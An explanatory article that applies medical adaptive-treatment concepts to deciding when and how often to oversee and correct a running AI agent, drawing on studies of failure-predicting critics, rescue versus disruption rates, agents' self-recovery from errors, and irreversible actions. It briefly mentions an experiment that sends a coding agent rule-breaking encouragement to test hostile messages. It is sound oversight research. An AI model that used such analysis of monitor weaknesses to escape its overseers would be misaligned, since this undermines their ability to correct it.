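# When and how often to intervene on a running AI agent: lessons from adaptive treatment research

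## What is an intervention on a running agent, and what does it share with medical treatment?

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task through a sequence of actions, such as searching a database or editing a file, and receives the result of each action before choosing the next. A person or a second model can oversee the agent, deciding many times during one task whether to intervene or let it continue. Medical statisticians have studied this kind of decision since the 1980s, because a doctor treating a long illness must decide at every visit whether to change the treatment. Their terms apply to agents with few changes.

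### An agent about to cancel an order

*Knowing When to Intervene* (Sawarni, Xing and colleagues, 2026) uses a customer-support agent that manages orders for an online shop as its running example. The example comes from τ-bench Retail, a benchmark in which an agent uses 16 tools to serve simulated customers. Each tool is a software function that reads or changes the shop's records. Suppose a customer writes to cancel an order. The agent finds the customer's account from an email address, retrieves the details of an order, and proposes a call to the tool that cancels it. The call has not run yet, so the shop's records are unchanged.

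An overseer who is watching could do any of the following:

- approve the call, so that it runs as proposed;
- block it, and leave the agent to find another way forward;
- replace it with a different action, such as the same cancellation with a corrected order number;
- add a message, either to the agent ("this customer has two open orders") or to the customer;
- refresh the agent's information by fetching the order's status again, in case the parcel has shipped in the meantime;
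- wait, and look again at the agent's next action;
- undo the cancellation after it has run, if the shop's system allows that.

Few real set-ups offer the whole list. In the experiments of Sawarni and colleagues, the reviewer is another language model, which can only approve the proposed call, replace it with one other call, or suggest one question for the customer. It reads the store policy, the conversation and the proposed call, and checks, for example, whether the customer has proved their identity and confirmed the change. It cannot query the shop's database, so it cannot find out for itself that the parcel has left.

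In this set-up, the intervention is the review itself, so a review that ends in approval still counts as one, even though the agent's call goes ahead as it would have anyway. An intervention also doesn't have to be an improvement. In another experiment, Sawarni and colleagues intervene by sending a coding agent notes that encourage it to break a rule, to learn when a hostile message does the most damage.

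### The terms, applied to the cancellation

A *run* is one attempt by an agent at one task, from its first action to its last. Here, a run covers everything the agent does from the customer's request to the end of the conversation.

A *decision point* is a moment in the run when the overseer can choose whether to intervene. The designer of the oversight decides in advance which moments count. In the retail example, a decision point occurs whenever the agent proposes a tool call, but not when it sends the customer an ordinary message. If the agent proposes several calls in one turn, the overseer makes a single decision about the whole batch, so one decision point can cover several actions.

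The *history* is everything the overseer has observed up to a decision point, including the overseer's own earlier interventions. Sawarni and colleagues write it as

Hₜ = (X, L₁, A₁, …, Aₜ₋₁, Lₜ).

X is the task. Lₜ is the new information at decision point t, including the action the agent now proposes. Aₜ equals 1 if the overseer intervenes at that point and 0 otherwise. The proposed cancellation is the third tool call, so its history H₃ contains the customer's request, the account lookup, the order details, the proposed cancellation, and a record of whether the overseer reviewed either lookup. It excludes A₃, the decision still to be made. It also excludes whatever happens inside the model, since the overseer sees only the model's inputs and outputs.

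An *intervention rule* maps the history to a decision about whether to intervene. Examples are "never intervene", "review every proposed cancellation", and "review a cancellation only if an earlier tool call returned an error". The last rule treats two identical proposals differently if only one of them came after a tool call that returned an error.

The *final outcome*, written Y, is what the overseer ultimately cares about and can measure at the end of the run. In the retail benchmark, it is whether the agent completed the task correctly. A *proximal outcome* is measured shortly after a decision point, such as whether the cancellation went through on the right order. A good proximal outcome does not guarantee a good final one, because the agent may cancel the right order and then mishandle the customer's next request.

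A *potential outcome* is the result that would occur under a given choice, whether or not anyone made that choice. Y(1) is the final outcome if the overseer reviews the call, and Y(0) is the final outcome if the call runs directly, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Both assume the same history at the proposed cancellation and the same rule for everything that comes later. If Y(0) = 0 and Y(1) = 1, the review is a *rescue* because it turns a run that would have failed into a success. If Y(0) = 1 and Y(1) = 0, it is a *disruption* because it turns a run that would have succeeded into a failure. If the two are equal, the review doesn't change the result but still takes time and money.

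This notation assumes that the outcome of a run depends only on the interventions in that run. Two agents that sell from the same limited stock could violate this assumption, because blocking a purchase in one run may leave an item available in the other.

### The clinician and the phone app

A clinician who treats a patient over months follows a similar rule. The survey *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics* (Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty, 2022) describes the typical case, in which the clinician raises the dose or switches treatments if the patient has not improved after a set period. Statisticians call a list of such decision rules, one for each stage of treatment, a *dynamic treatment regime*. It is dynamic because the treatment changes with the patient's condition.

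Murphy (2003), in *Optimal dynamic treatment regimes*, gives an example that fits on one line. Fast Track, an American programme to prevent conduct disorders and drug use in children at risk, sent counsellors on home visits to families. At the end of each semester the counsellor filled in a six-item questionnaire on parenting and family life, and the answers added up to a score S, with low scores for families in greater need. The score fixed the number of visits in the following semester:

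- 16 visits if S was 8 or less;
- 8 visits if S was between 9 and 16;
- 4 visits if S was 17 or more.

According to Murphy, the programme's designers thought that too many visits could do harm, so they did not give every family all 16. Families might come to depend on the counsellor, be stigmatised, or drop out. Similarly, an overseer who considers reviewing every action of an agent worries that some reviews will spoil work that was going well.

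Decisions can also come much more often than once a semester. *Micro-Randomized Trials* (Klasnja, Hekler and colleagues, 2015) describes HeartSteps, a phone app that works with an activity-tracking wristband to get inactive people walking. The app has five decision points a day: the morning commute, lunch, mid-afternoon, the evening commute and after dinner. That makes 210 per person over the six-week study. At each one, the app either sends a suggestion suited to the time, place and weather, or sends nothing. A natural proximal outcome is the number of steps in the 60 minutes after a suggestion. The final outcome, which health researchers call *distal*, is whether the person reaches and keeps up the recommended 150 minutes of moderate activity a week.

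Klasnja and colleagues distinguish "pull" interventions, which a person must ask for, from "push" interventions, which software decides when to deliver. A smoker who opens an app during a craving is using a pull intervention, whereas HeartSteps delivers push interventions. The same distinction applies to overseeing agents. Some agents can stop and request help, but this works only if the agent has detected that something is wrong. An overseer who watches the run can intervene even if the agent has not detected the problem.

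### Where the two medical fields came from

James Robins, who laid the foundations for the study of treatments that change over time, trained as a physician, not a statistician. *Causal Etiology of the Research of James M. Robins* (Richardson and Rotnitzky, 2014) traces this work to an occupational health clinic he helped found at Yale. Robins testified in workers' compensation cases, where the recurring question was whether workplace chemicals had more probably than not caused a death or illness. Most biostatisticians then believed that only a randomized trial could establish a cause, but assigning workers to breathe harmful chemicals would have been unethical.

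In 1982 Robins began studying exposures and treatments that vary over time. One prompt was a paper by Ethel Gilbert on a puzzle in workplace studies, where people who stay in a job accumulate the most exposure but tend to be healthier. The other, according to Richardson and Rotnitzky, was Robins's own experience of adjusting patients' treatment as their symptoms and laboratory results changed. *A new approach to causal inference in mortality studies*, published in 1986, extended Jerzy Neyman and Donald Rubin's idea of a potential outcome from a single treatment to a sequence of treatments, each of which may depend on what has happened so far. The work was hard to read and slow to gain acceptance. A major statistical journal first published Robins's research on the subject in 1992, after many rejections.

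The term "dynamic treatment regime" was in use by 2001, when *Marginal mean models for dynamic regimes*, by Murphy, van der Laan and Robins, defined it as a list of rules for tailoring the level of treatment to a person's changing severity. Until then, researchers had mainly studied what a given regime would achieve. In 2003, Murphy proposed a way to estimate the best regime from data, meaning the one that produces the highest average outcome. *A tutorial on optimal dynamic treatment regimes* (2025) credits that paper and a 2004 paper by Robins with pioneering the search for the best regime.

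The phone apps originated separately, in behavioural health research. Once phones and wristbands could track a person's location and movement all day, designers began to build *just-in-time adaptive interventions*, which aim to give the right kind and amount of support at the right moment. Nahum-Shani and colleagues observed in *Just-in-Time Adaptive Interventions (JITAIs) in Mobile Health* (2018) that designers had built many of these apps with little evidence or theory. They set out the components that any such intervention needs.

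In *Reinforcement Learning in Modern Biostatistics*, Deliu, Williams and Chakraborty describe both traditions with the same six parts: decision points, intervention options, the information used to tailor the decision, decision rules, proximal outcomes and a final outcome. The cancellation run has all six, so the terms apply to it directly.

| In medicine | On a running agent | In the cancellation run |
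|---|---|---|
| Patient | Agent | The customer-support agent |
| Symptom | Observed history | The request, the two lookups, any earlier reviews, the proposed call |
| Dose | Intervention | A review of the proposed cancellation |
| Treatment regime | Intervention rule | "Review every proposed cancellation" |
| Side effect | Disruption | A review that makes a correct cancellation fail |

The analogy between treatment and intervention is inexact in some ways. A dose can vary in amount, like the 16, 8 or 4 visits in Fast Track, but the notation above only represents whether an overseer intervenes. A patient can also have a side effect and still recover, whereas disruption means the whole run fails.

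Agents also have something in common with each of the two medical fields. Trials of dynamic treatment regimes usually have two to four decision points, weeks or months apart, and aim at the final outcome. Just-in-time interventions have hundreds or thousands of decision points, sometimes minutes apart, and aim at the proximal outcome because the final one is too distant to guide each decision. An agent's decision points are as close together as those in a just-in-time intervention, but its run ends soon, and in a benchmark the final outcome is available immediately afterward.

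### What makes both problems hard

An intervention changes what happens next, including the later chances to intervene. Suppose the reviewer responds to the proposed cancellation by asking the customer a question, and the customer decides to keep the order. The agent then proposes other calls, or none, and decision points that would have arisen never do. The same feedback occurs in medicine. Richardson and Rotnitzky give the example of a patient with HIV who may receive drugs at two times. Just before the second, the doctor measures the patient's CD4 count, a count of immune cells. The earlier treatment affects that count, and the doctor may use it to decide whether to give the later treatment.

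For this reason the value of one intervention depends on the ones that follow it. Imagine that the customer has two open orders and the agent has picked the wrong one. The overseer could catch the mistake when the agent looks up the order's details, or later, when it proposes the cancellation. Write Y(a₁, a₂) for the final outcome, where a₁ says whether the overseer reviews the lookup and a₂ whether the overseer reviews the cancellation. If either review is enough to catch the mistake, then

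Y(0, 0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = Y(0, 1) = Y(1, 1) = 1.

Reviewing the lookup improves the outcome by Y(1, 0) − Y(0, 0) = 1 if nobody will review the cancellation, but by Y(1, 1) − Y(0, 1) = 0 if somebody will, so its effect depends on what the overseer does afterwards. The separate effects also don't add up, because each review alone gains 1 over no review, and the two together still gain only 1. We therefore have to evaluate a rule as a whole.

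The other difficulty is that we can observe only one potential outcome for each run or patient, the one that follows from the choices actually made. Two yes-or-no decisions already give four potential outcomes, and the number grows quickly with more decisions. Murphy notes that most of a subject's potential outcomes are therefore missing from any data set. In HeartSteps, the 210 decision points allow about 10⁶³ different sequences of sending and not sending, and each participant experiences only one.

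An overseer who corrects the agent's order number and then sees the run succeed cannot conclude that it would have failed without the correction, since agents sometimes notice their own errors at the next step. If the overseer lets the call proceed unreviewed and the run fails, they cannot tell whether a review would have saved it. Unlike a clinician, the overseer can restore the run to its earlier state and try the other choice, although the restarted agent may not behave as it did before.

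Statisticians therefore study averages instead of individual cases. E[Y(1, 1)] is the average outcome if the overseer made both reviews in every run, and E[Y(π)] is the average outcome if the overseer followed the rule π throughout. Each run shows only one of its potential outcomes, but these averages can be estimated from many runs if the runs that received an intervention are comparable with those that did not. Random assignment makes the two groups comparable. If the overseer instead steps in when a run looks bad, the groups are not comparable, because the runs that received an intervention already looked worse beforehand.

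## When does correcting an agent in mid-run do more good than harm?

A common way to oversee an agent is to add a second model, called a critic, which estimates during the run how likely the agent is to fail. The system intervenes when that probability gets high. This design assumes that a critic which predicts failure well will also help to prevent it. *The Intervention Paradox* (Vasudev, Russak and colleagues, 2026) tested the assumption on three agents, using a critic that had predicted failure well in earlier tests. Intervening lowered one agent's success rate on a set of questions by about 26 percentage points, and it clearly helped only where an agent was failing almost every task. The paper explains this pattern by counting rescues, where intervening saves a run that would have failed, and disruptions, where it spoils a run that would have succeeded.

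### The accounting

Suppose an agent attempts the same tasks twice, once alone and once with the critic. Let p be the share of tasks it fails alone. Let r, the rescue rate, be the share of those failures that the critic rescues, and d, the disruption rate, the share of the successes that it disrupts. Rescues then make up p·r of all tasks and disruptions (1 − p)·d, so

change in success = p·r − (1 − p)·d.

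This is positive when p·r > (1 − p)·d. Collecting the terms in p gives p(r + d) > d, so intervention helps only if

p > d / (r + d).

If rescue and disruption are equally likely, intervention does more good than harm only when the agent would otherwise fail more than half its tasks. If disruption is three times as likely as rescue, that threshold rises to three quarters.

For example, the agent Qwen-3-8B, working alone, correctly answered 58 of 100 questions in one batch from HotPotQA. This benchmark's questions require combining several facts. With the critic, the agent gained 7 of the 42 it had failed (r = 17%) and lost 11 of the 58 it had got right (d = 19%). Its 42% failure rate was below the resulting threshold of 53%, and its score fell from 58 to 54.

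Vasudev and colleagues propose measuring these rates in a small pilot before switching a critic on. They ran one with Qwen-3-8B on 50 tasks from ALFWorld, a text simulation of household chores. The agent failed about 89% of the time, with a rescue rate of about 12% and a disruption rate of about 56%. The threshold is 0.56 / (0.12 + 0.56), or 82%, which is below 89%, so intervention should help. The expected gain is

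0.89 × 0.12 − 0.11 × 0.56 = 0.107 − 0.062 = 0.045,

or about 4.5 points. The pilot measured 4.7. This agreement confirms nothing, because the formula only rearranges the pilot's own counts. With the unrounded failure rate of 89.3% it gives 4.7 as well.

The pilot was also very small for estimating d, since an agent that nearly always fails leaves few successes to disrupt. The published percentages fit 150 runs (each task three times) in which the agent alone succeeded 16 times. If those are the counts, 9 of the 16 successes became failures, which is the 56%, and 16 of the 134 failures became successes. Even if rescues and disruptions were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 16 to 9 would occur nearly a quarter of the time.

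### The experiment

The critic was a fine-tuned version of Qwen3-0.6B, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters. Vasudev and colleagues trained it on 7,636 steps from agent runs, labelling each step by whether its run eventually succeeded. On new tasks it reached an AUROC of 0.94, which means it rated a random step from a failed run as riskier than a random step from a successful run 94% of the time.

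When the critic's estimated probability of failure exceeded 60%, the system used one of two methods. *Rollback* undid the agent's last action and let it try again. *Append* let the action stand and added a warning that it might lead to failure. Neither method included an explanation of what was wrong. The system could intervene at most three times per run, and the agent could take at most 15 actions. The researchers tested four versions, pairing each method with either the critic's raw probabilities or calibrated ones, which were rescaled to match how often runs really fail.

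They used three benchmarks: HotPotQA, ALFWorld and GAIA, which sets a general assistant questions that call for web searches and other tools.

| Benchmark | Agent | Success alone (%) | Success with the critic, worst to best version (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotPotQA, 100 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 57.0 | 49.7 to 54.7 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 70.3 | 66.7 to 70.3 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 64.0 | 34.7 to 38.5 |
| GAIA, 30 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 18.9 | 8.9 to 14.5 |
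| | GLM-4.7 | 34.4 | 23.3 to 31.1 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 46.7 | 12.2 to 16.7 |
| ALFWorld, 202 tasks | Qwen-3-8B | 5.8 | 6.9 to 8.6 |
| | GLM-4.7 | 14.7 | 13.4 to 15.8 |
| | MiniMax-M2.1 | 16.1 | 15.3 to 16.6 |

No version improved any agent on HotPotQA or GAIA. Even the least harmful one lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by about 26 points on HotPotQA and 30 on GAIA. The number of interventions doesn't explain why this agent's score fell so much more than the others'. With raw probabilities, the critic intervened 2.4 to 2.8 times per task on all three agents, but on HotPotQA rollback lowered MiniMax-M2.1's score by 26 points and Qwen-3-8B's by 4, and didn't change GLM-4.7's. MiniMax-M2.1 often got stuck in a loop of interventions and ran out of steps, and the share of its HotPotQA runs that ended without an answer rose from 3% to 46%.

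Qwen-3-8B's score on ALFWorld rose from 5.8% to 8.6% with warnings (2.8 points) and to 7.9% with rollback (2.1 points). The paper also mentions a 4.7-point gain from rollback alongside these full results, but that figure comes from the 50-task pilot.

The full evaluation is the only real test of the pilot's forecast. The forecast was right about the direction of the effect but much too high on its size. With the full set's failure rate of 94.2%, the pilot's r and d imply a gain of 8.1 points, about four times what rollback achieved. The evidence for any gain is modest. The p-value for the 2.8 points is 0.014, or 0.056 after multiplying by the four versions tried, and Vasudev and colleagues treat the result as directional.

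### Would a better critic have helped?

Vasudev and colleagues tested whether the critic was intervening at the wrong moments, using Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA, where the agent alone scored 57%. They tried six thresholds for the predicted probability of failure, from 0.4 to 0.9. Success ranged from 43% to 54%, so no threshold beat leaving the agent alone. The critic scored 51% at its standard threshold, compared with 49% for intervening equally often at random. An experiment of this size can't reliably detect differences under about 5 points, so the critic may have been slightly better than chance.

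Most of the harm came at the start. In every HotPotQA run that intervention disrupted, the agent working alone had reached the right answer at step 0 or 1. When asked which star of *Roseanne* appears in *Scream 2*, the agent had the answer immediately, but the critic intervened and the agent began to search. The search triggered another intervention, and the run ended without an answer. Vasudev and colleagues therefore advise waiting until step 2 to intervene, which they estimate would recover 2 or 3 points. On ALFWorld, however, allowing only late interventions eliminated the gain. Warnings scored 5.8%, the same as the agent alone, and rollback scored 4.3%.

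They also calculated what a perfect critic could achieve on HotPotQA by counting interventions only on runs that would otherwise have failed. This removes disruption, so the gain is p·r. The gain was 7.7 points for Qwen-3-8B, 4.7 for GLM-4.7 and 4.0 for MiniMax-M2.1. For Qwen-3-8B this implies a rescue rate of 18%, so more than four in five failing runs would still have failed with a perfect critic.

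Letting the agent finish the task twice and keeping the better result would add more (11.0, 6.7 and 11.0 points). These gains assume a perfect judge of finished runs, which is also hard to find. When only one of two runs had succeeded, the critic picked it in 7 of 11 cases for GLM-4.7 and 2 of 8 for Qwen-3-8B. Running a task twice is also impossible when its actions have lasting effects, such as cancelling a customer's order.

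### Risk and benefit

In medicine, a patient's *risk* is the probability of a bad outcome without treatment, and the *benefit* is how much treatment would reduce that probability. *The High-benefit Approach* contrasts treating the people at highest risk, which is the traditional practice, with treating those who would benefit most.

The two groups can look different. *Absolute risk-based versus individualized benefit approaches for determining statin eligibility*, a modelling study of Chinese adults, compared people aged 40 to 60 who would qualify for statins, which lower cholesterol, under only one of the two approaches. Those with lower risk but high benefit had an average LDL cholesterol of 4.0 mmol/L and an average systolic blood pressure of 145 mmHg. Those with high risk but lower benefit averaged 2.4 mmol/L and 165 mmHg. Much of the second group's risk came from high blood pressure,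 which statins don't treat.

A critic that predicts failure estimates risk, which is the probability that Y(0) = 0 given the history, where Y(0) is the outcome without an intervention. The overseer needs the benefit, which is the average of Y(1) − Y(0) given the same history, where Y(1) is the outcome with an intervention. A critic trained only on runs without interventions has no data on Y(1), so it cannot learn from more such runs which ones an intervention would save.

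Risk still matters, because a correction can't rescue a run that was going to succeed anyway. *A standardized framework for risk-based assessment of treatment effect heterogeneity* compared two kinds of blood-pressure drug and found that patients at low risk of a heart attack gained almost nothing from taking one rather than the other. If a treatment removes the same fraction of everyone's risk and does no harm, ranking patients by risk also ranks them by benefit. The same would hold for agents if corrections rescued the same fraction of failing runs at every level of risk and never disrupted a run that would have succeeded.

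Evidence from coding agents suggests that the rescue rate varies widely. In *RIPPLE*, Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained an agent to notice and repair its own mistakes, then compared it with the untrained agent at 800 points where a run had gone off course. They sorted these points by whether the history contained enough evidence to find the cause and whether the agent could still repair the code in its remaining steps. Where both held, training raised success from 42.7% to 63.1%. Where neither held, it raised success from 12.8% to 14.5%. A failure predictor would flag the points where neither held first, although training helped least there. The comparison concerns self-correction after training, but an outside overseer also has little chance of rescuing a run that the agent can no longer repair in the steps it has left.

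Health services sometimes use both risk and predicted benefit. In *Comparing Alternative Approaches to Care Management Prioritization*, a study of Medicaid patients in the United States, researchers first selected the 30% at highest risk and then ranked them by predicted benefit. *Benefit and harm of intensive blood pressure treatment* predicts benefit and harm separately for each patient. Similar work on agents has begun. In *When Harnesses Lose the Signal*, Xiao, Wang and colleagues (2026) separately predict success with and without an intervention, and Sawarni and colleagues find that the effect of a review varies with the action and the state of the run.

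### How far do these results carry?

The interventions that Vasudev and colleagues tested were deliberately crude, and better ones can do much more. Xu and colleagues restarted their trained agent from identical states and changed only the critique it received. The agent recovered within eight turns in 62.9% of cases with a specific critique, 42.0% with a generic one of the same length, 39.8% with none and 25.6% with a fluent but misdirected one. The generic critique was barely better than none. *Actionable Hallucination Detection* (2026) similarly reports that specific feedback cut false blocks more than threefold compared with generic feedback.

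Better interventions also lower the threshold, d/(r + d), so it is not fixed for a given agent or benchmark. Xu and colleagues tested agents on SWE-bench Pro, a software repair benchmark on which the untrained agent solved 50.8% of tasks. Prompting that agent to reflect at regular intervals rescued 6.6% of all tasks and disrupted 4.8%, for a threshold of 41%. Their trained agent rescued 8.8% and disrupted 2.3%, for a threshold of 20%.

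Polezhaev, Liskavets and colleagues (2026), in *Training Advisors for LLM Agents from Task Outcomes*, trained a critic to give advice in the middle of a run and rewarded it based on whether the agent then succeeded, which is much closer to measuring benefit. On ALFWorld, this critic raised the success rate of a small agent, Qwen3-4B, from 23.8% to 49.7%. Before training, the same critic lowered it to 20.2%. These results aren't directly comparable with the 2.8-point gain above, because here the agent asked for advice itself and had 50 actions instead of 15. But they show that the low ceiling Vasudev and colleagues found is specific to their interventions and doesn't apply to correction in general.

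Advice from a capable model can make an agent perform worse. In the same study, the larger agent, Qwen3.8-27B, scored 46.6% alone on a set of multi-step questions. Its score fell to 41.1% with advice from Kimi K3, a strong general model with no special training as a critic, and rose to 55.9% with advice from the small trained critic.

In *Steer, Don't Solve*, Gandhi, Xie and colleagues (2026) gave six coding agents advice every 5 or 10 steps, which raised their success rates by 5.6 to 16 percentage points. All six had solved fewer than 22% of the tasks alone, so the advice could rescue many failing runs and had few successful ones to disrupt. Even so, advice from an untrained critic lowered one agent's success rate from 20.4% to 16.8%.

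There is much less evidence that correction helps agents that usually succeed. On 20 airline customer-service tasks, Polezhaev and colleagues' critic raised Qwen3.8-27B's success rate from 74.4% to 78.1%, with a standard error of about 2 points on each figure. Advice from Kimi K3 lowered the rate to 62.5%.

Vasudev and colleagues' critic was also weaker in use than its AUROC suggests. In the HotPotQA batch described earlier, 78 of the 100 runs received at least three interventions, although the agent alone would have failed only 42 questions. So at least 36 runs on questions it could answer went through the maximum number of corrections. The AUROC came from runs on just 21 test tasks, without any interventions, and those runs look different from one whose history already contains two warnings. These problems weaken the claim that *accurate* prediction failed to help. The calculation for a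 perfect critic is better evidence, though it applies only to rollback.

The size of the agents is a lesser concern. Qwen-3-8B, which was used in the pilot and had the only clear gain, is small by current standards, but MiniMax-M2.1 is large and had the biggest loss.

A more basic problem is that r and d partly measure luck, because an agent can fail a task once and pass it the next time without help. Qwen-3-8B averaged 57% on HotPotQA, but at least one of two runs succeeded on 68% of the questions. A second run without any critic would therefore turn about 11 of every 43 failures into successes (26%) and 11 of every 57 successes into failures (19%). In the batch above, the corresponding rates with the critic were 17% and 19%. With enough runs, the net change in success is still a fair measure of the critic's effect, but the separate rates are fair measures only if the two runs share the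 same history and random choices up to the intervention.

The published totals for r and d may count individual interventions instead of tasks, in which case they can't go into the formula. For Qwen-3-8B on HotPotQA and GAIA combined, Vasudev and colleagues list 66 rescues and 31 disruptions, which would be a clear gain, but the agent succeeded less often on both benchmarks in every version.

The values of r and d also vary within a run. Polezhaev and colleagues found that Qwen3-4B succeeded on a question-answering task 17.8% of the time when a critic advised it at step 3, and 30.9% of the time when the same critic advised it at step 4. A single threshold for a whole benchmark averages over such differences, so it can help an overseer decide whether to use a critic, but not when in a run the critic should intervene.

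For that first decision, the pilot should include more than 50 tasks when the agent rarely succeeds. At the pilot's success rate of 10.7%, it would take about 470 runs to observe even 50 successes that an intervention could disrupt.

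## Should an overseer act at the first error or wait?

Whether an overseer should act at the first error or wait depends on how often and how quickly errors go away without help, and on what the agent could break in the meantime. Agents often repair their own mistakes, so stepping in at the first error will sometimes interrupt an agent that was about to fix it, but waiting will sometimes let a repairable error get worse.

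### How often agents recover by themselves

For *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) collected 1,259 existing runs into a dataset called ReInBench and marked 1,403 errors in them. An error here is a wrong state that may lead to failure, such as text typed into the wrong field or an action repeated without progress. Most of the runs come from OSWorld, a benchmark in which agents operate a desktop computer to edit documents, fill in spreadsheets or browse. The other 273 come from Online-Mind2Web, a set of tasks on websites. The researchers did not intervene in any of the runs, so the study shows what happens when an overseer waits but not what acting would have achieved.

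In one run, the agent had to look up a flight on Delta's website. At step 3 it clicked the browser's address bar instead of the departure field, and at step 4 it typed "SEA" there. It recognised the problem at step 5 and reopened Delta's site at step 8. An overseer who stepped in at step 4 would have corrected an error that the agent noticed itself one step later.

Agents recovered from 659 of 1,202 errors (54.8%) on the desktop tasks and 66 of 201 (32.8%) on the web tasks. The median recovery took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. Agents usually noticed an error within about a step. Repair times varied more, although agents fixed 73.3% of the desktop errors they visibly noticed and repaired within two steps of noticing them.

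These medians cover only the errors the agent recovered from. On desktop tasks, the agent recovers from 54.8% of errors and resolves about half of those within two steps, which is little more than a quarter of all errors. An overseer who sees an error persist after two steps can't tell whether the agent needs more time or is stuck.

Recovery rates also differed between agents. Claude Sonnet 4.5 recovered from 65.9% of its desktop errors, Kimi K2.5 from 60.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet from 45.6%. On tasks where all three made errors, the rates were 64.4%, 52.7% and 43.8%, so easier tasks don't explain the gap between the two Claude models. Among shared tasks on which at least one agent repaired all its errors, all three did so on 7.8% and exactly one did on 52.9%. A recovery rate measured on one agent is therefore a poor guide to another. All of these models are older than the leading ones of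 late 2026, which may recover more often.

The difference between desktop and web tasks may also partly reflect a difference between agents, because every web run came from a separate agent running GPT-5. The web records also had no screenshots, which made recovery harder to confirm. In both settings, an error counts as unrecovered if the run ended before the agent repaired it, so errors near the end of a run had little chance of being repaired. Two language models marked the errors independently and three researchers checked every one, but the researchers could see the models' labels.

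Recovering from an error is only a proximal outcome. In the 727 runs with errors, agents completed the task 60.0% of the time when they repaired every error, 18.0% when they repaired some and 20.6% when they repaired none. Task difficulty probably explains part of this difference, since an easy task is easier both to finish and to recover in.

Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from repairing their own errors. After repairing one error, an agent repaired 76.0% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of later errors of other types. If agents do learn this way, an intervention could deprive them of useful experience. But a simpler explanation is that the agent probably found that type of error easy to repair from the start. To separate the two explanations, one would have to compare runs where the agent repaired the first error with runs where an overseer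 repaired it.

### What waiting gains and loses

An invented example shows how these rates affect the decision. Suppose an agent would correct 55% of its errors on its own. Intervening at once fixes 40% of the other errors, but it also disrupts the agent's repair of 20% of the errors it would have corrected itself. Disrupting the repair of one error doesn't necessarily spoil the whole run.

The alternative is to wait two steps, by which time half of the recoverers are visibly done, and then to intervene on every error that remains. The delay makes the remaining errors harder to fix, so the fix rate slips from 40% to 36%. Out of 100 errors, each rule resolves the following numbers:

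| Rule | Resolved among the 55 that would self-recover | Resolved among the other 45 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervene | 55 | 0 | 55 |
| Act at once | 55 × 0.8 = 44 | 45 × 0.40 = 18 | 62 |
| Wait two steps, then act | 27.5 + 27.5 × 0.8 = 49.5 | 45 × 0.36 = 16.2 | 65.7 |

Waiting does better because it avoids the risk of disrupting 27.5 recoveries. It would no longer do better if the fix rate fell below about 28%, since 49.5 + 45 × 0.278 = 62.

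More generally, let s be the share of errors that would self-recover, w the share of those that finish during the wait, and d the disruption rate. Let f₀ and f₁ be the fix rates before and after the wait. Waiting is better when

s·w·d > (1 − s)(f₀ − f₁).

The left side (0.055 in the example) is the disruption that waiting avoids, and the right side (0.018) is the fixes that it loses.

The answer is sensitive to the recovery rate, s. With Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate of 65.9% and everything else unchanged, waiting is better unless the fix rate drops from 40% to below about 21%. With the web tasks' rate of 32.8%, waiting is better only if the fix rate stays above about 35%.

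Each further wait also helps less than the one before. If half of the remaining runs that would recover without help finish in the next two steps, waiting again avoids only half as much disruption as the previous wait, and is worthwhile only if the fix rate falls by less than about 6 more points. An overseer who waited for all of these runs to finish might wait 78 steps.

The invented rates for fixing and disrupting are not far from measured ones. In *Sentry*, Ji, Lu and colleagues (2026) built a system that watches an agent and sends it guidance when it detects a problem such as a loop. At 200 such moments, they continued the run twice from the same state, once with guidance and once without. Without guidance, the agent recovered within ten steps in 67 cases. With guidance, it failed to recover in 12 of those 67 cases (18%) and recovered in 66 of the other 133 (50%). Luck inflates both rates,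 as it does when whole runs are compared, and the agent was a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. These pairs also don't show how quickly the fix rate falls with delay. Measuring that requires restarting the same run and intervening at different times.

### When the next step is irreversible

So far, every unresolved error has counted the same. Now suppose that in 2 of every 100 errors, the agent does something irreversible within the two steps, such as cancelling the wrong order in a shop that can't restore it. Assume that stepping in at once always prevents this action, even when it doesn't repair the error, and that nobody can repair the error afterwards.

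Waiting then resolves 49.5 + 43 × 0.36 = 65.0 errors out of 100. That is still 3 more than acting at once, but waiting also allows two irreversible actions. If each of them does more additional harm than leaving 1.5 errors unresolved, as a wrong payment or a deleted database easily would, the overseer should act at once.

The overseer should therefore consider the agent's next action as well as the error. If an agent has picked the wrong order and its next call only looks up the delivery date, waiting does little harm. If its next call cancels the order, the overseer has to step in before that call runs to prevent the wrong cancellation. An overseer who sees each call before it runs, like the reviewer in the retail example, can let the lookup go ahead and stop the cancellation.

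Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each completed 20 tasks with a web agent they could pause or override. Some stopped the agent before it had made any mistake, especially when a mistake could not have been undone and an earlier error had already forced them to repeat the task.

### Predicting which errors will persist

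Instead of waiting after every error, an overseer who could predict which ones would persist could act on those at once and leave the rest alone. Duan and colleagues built a tool called ReCoF to make this prediction. Its input is the task and up to five steps of the run, ending with the error. Classifiers trained on past errors use the text and screenshots to estimate whether the agent will recover, and a language model makes a separate prediction. ReCoF combines these results, weighting the classifiers differently depending on the language model's prediction.

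The researchers tested it on 238 errors from desktop tasks that it had not seen in training:

| Agent | Persisting errors that ReCoF flagged (%) | Flagged errors that did persist (%) | All predictions that were right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 74.7 | 69.6 | 73.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 64.4 | 72.2 | 76.5 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 58.9 | 71.1 | 77.1 |

ReCoF's predictions are better than guessing, but not by much. The published percentages for Kimi K2.5 are consistent with a test set of 55 errors, 37 of which the agent recovered from. Always predicting recovery would have been right 67% of the time, compared with 77% for ReCoF. ReCoF also missed about four in ten of the errors that persisted for that agent.

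Even so, a predictor of this quality could be useful. In the invented example, suppose the overseer acts at once, but only on errors that ReCoF flags. At its rates for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, ReCoF flags 75% of the errors that will persist and, by calculation, about 26% of those that will recover. The overseer then resolves 65.6% of errors, almost the same share as if it had waited two steps. But it intervenes on only 48% of errors, compared with 72.5% when it waits and then acts on those that remain.

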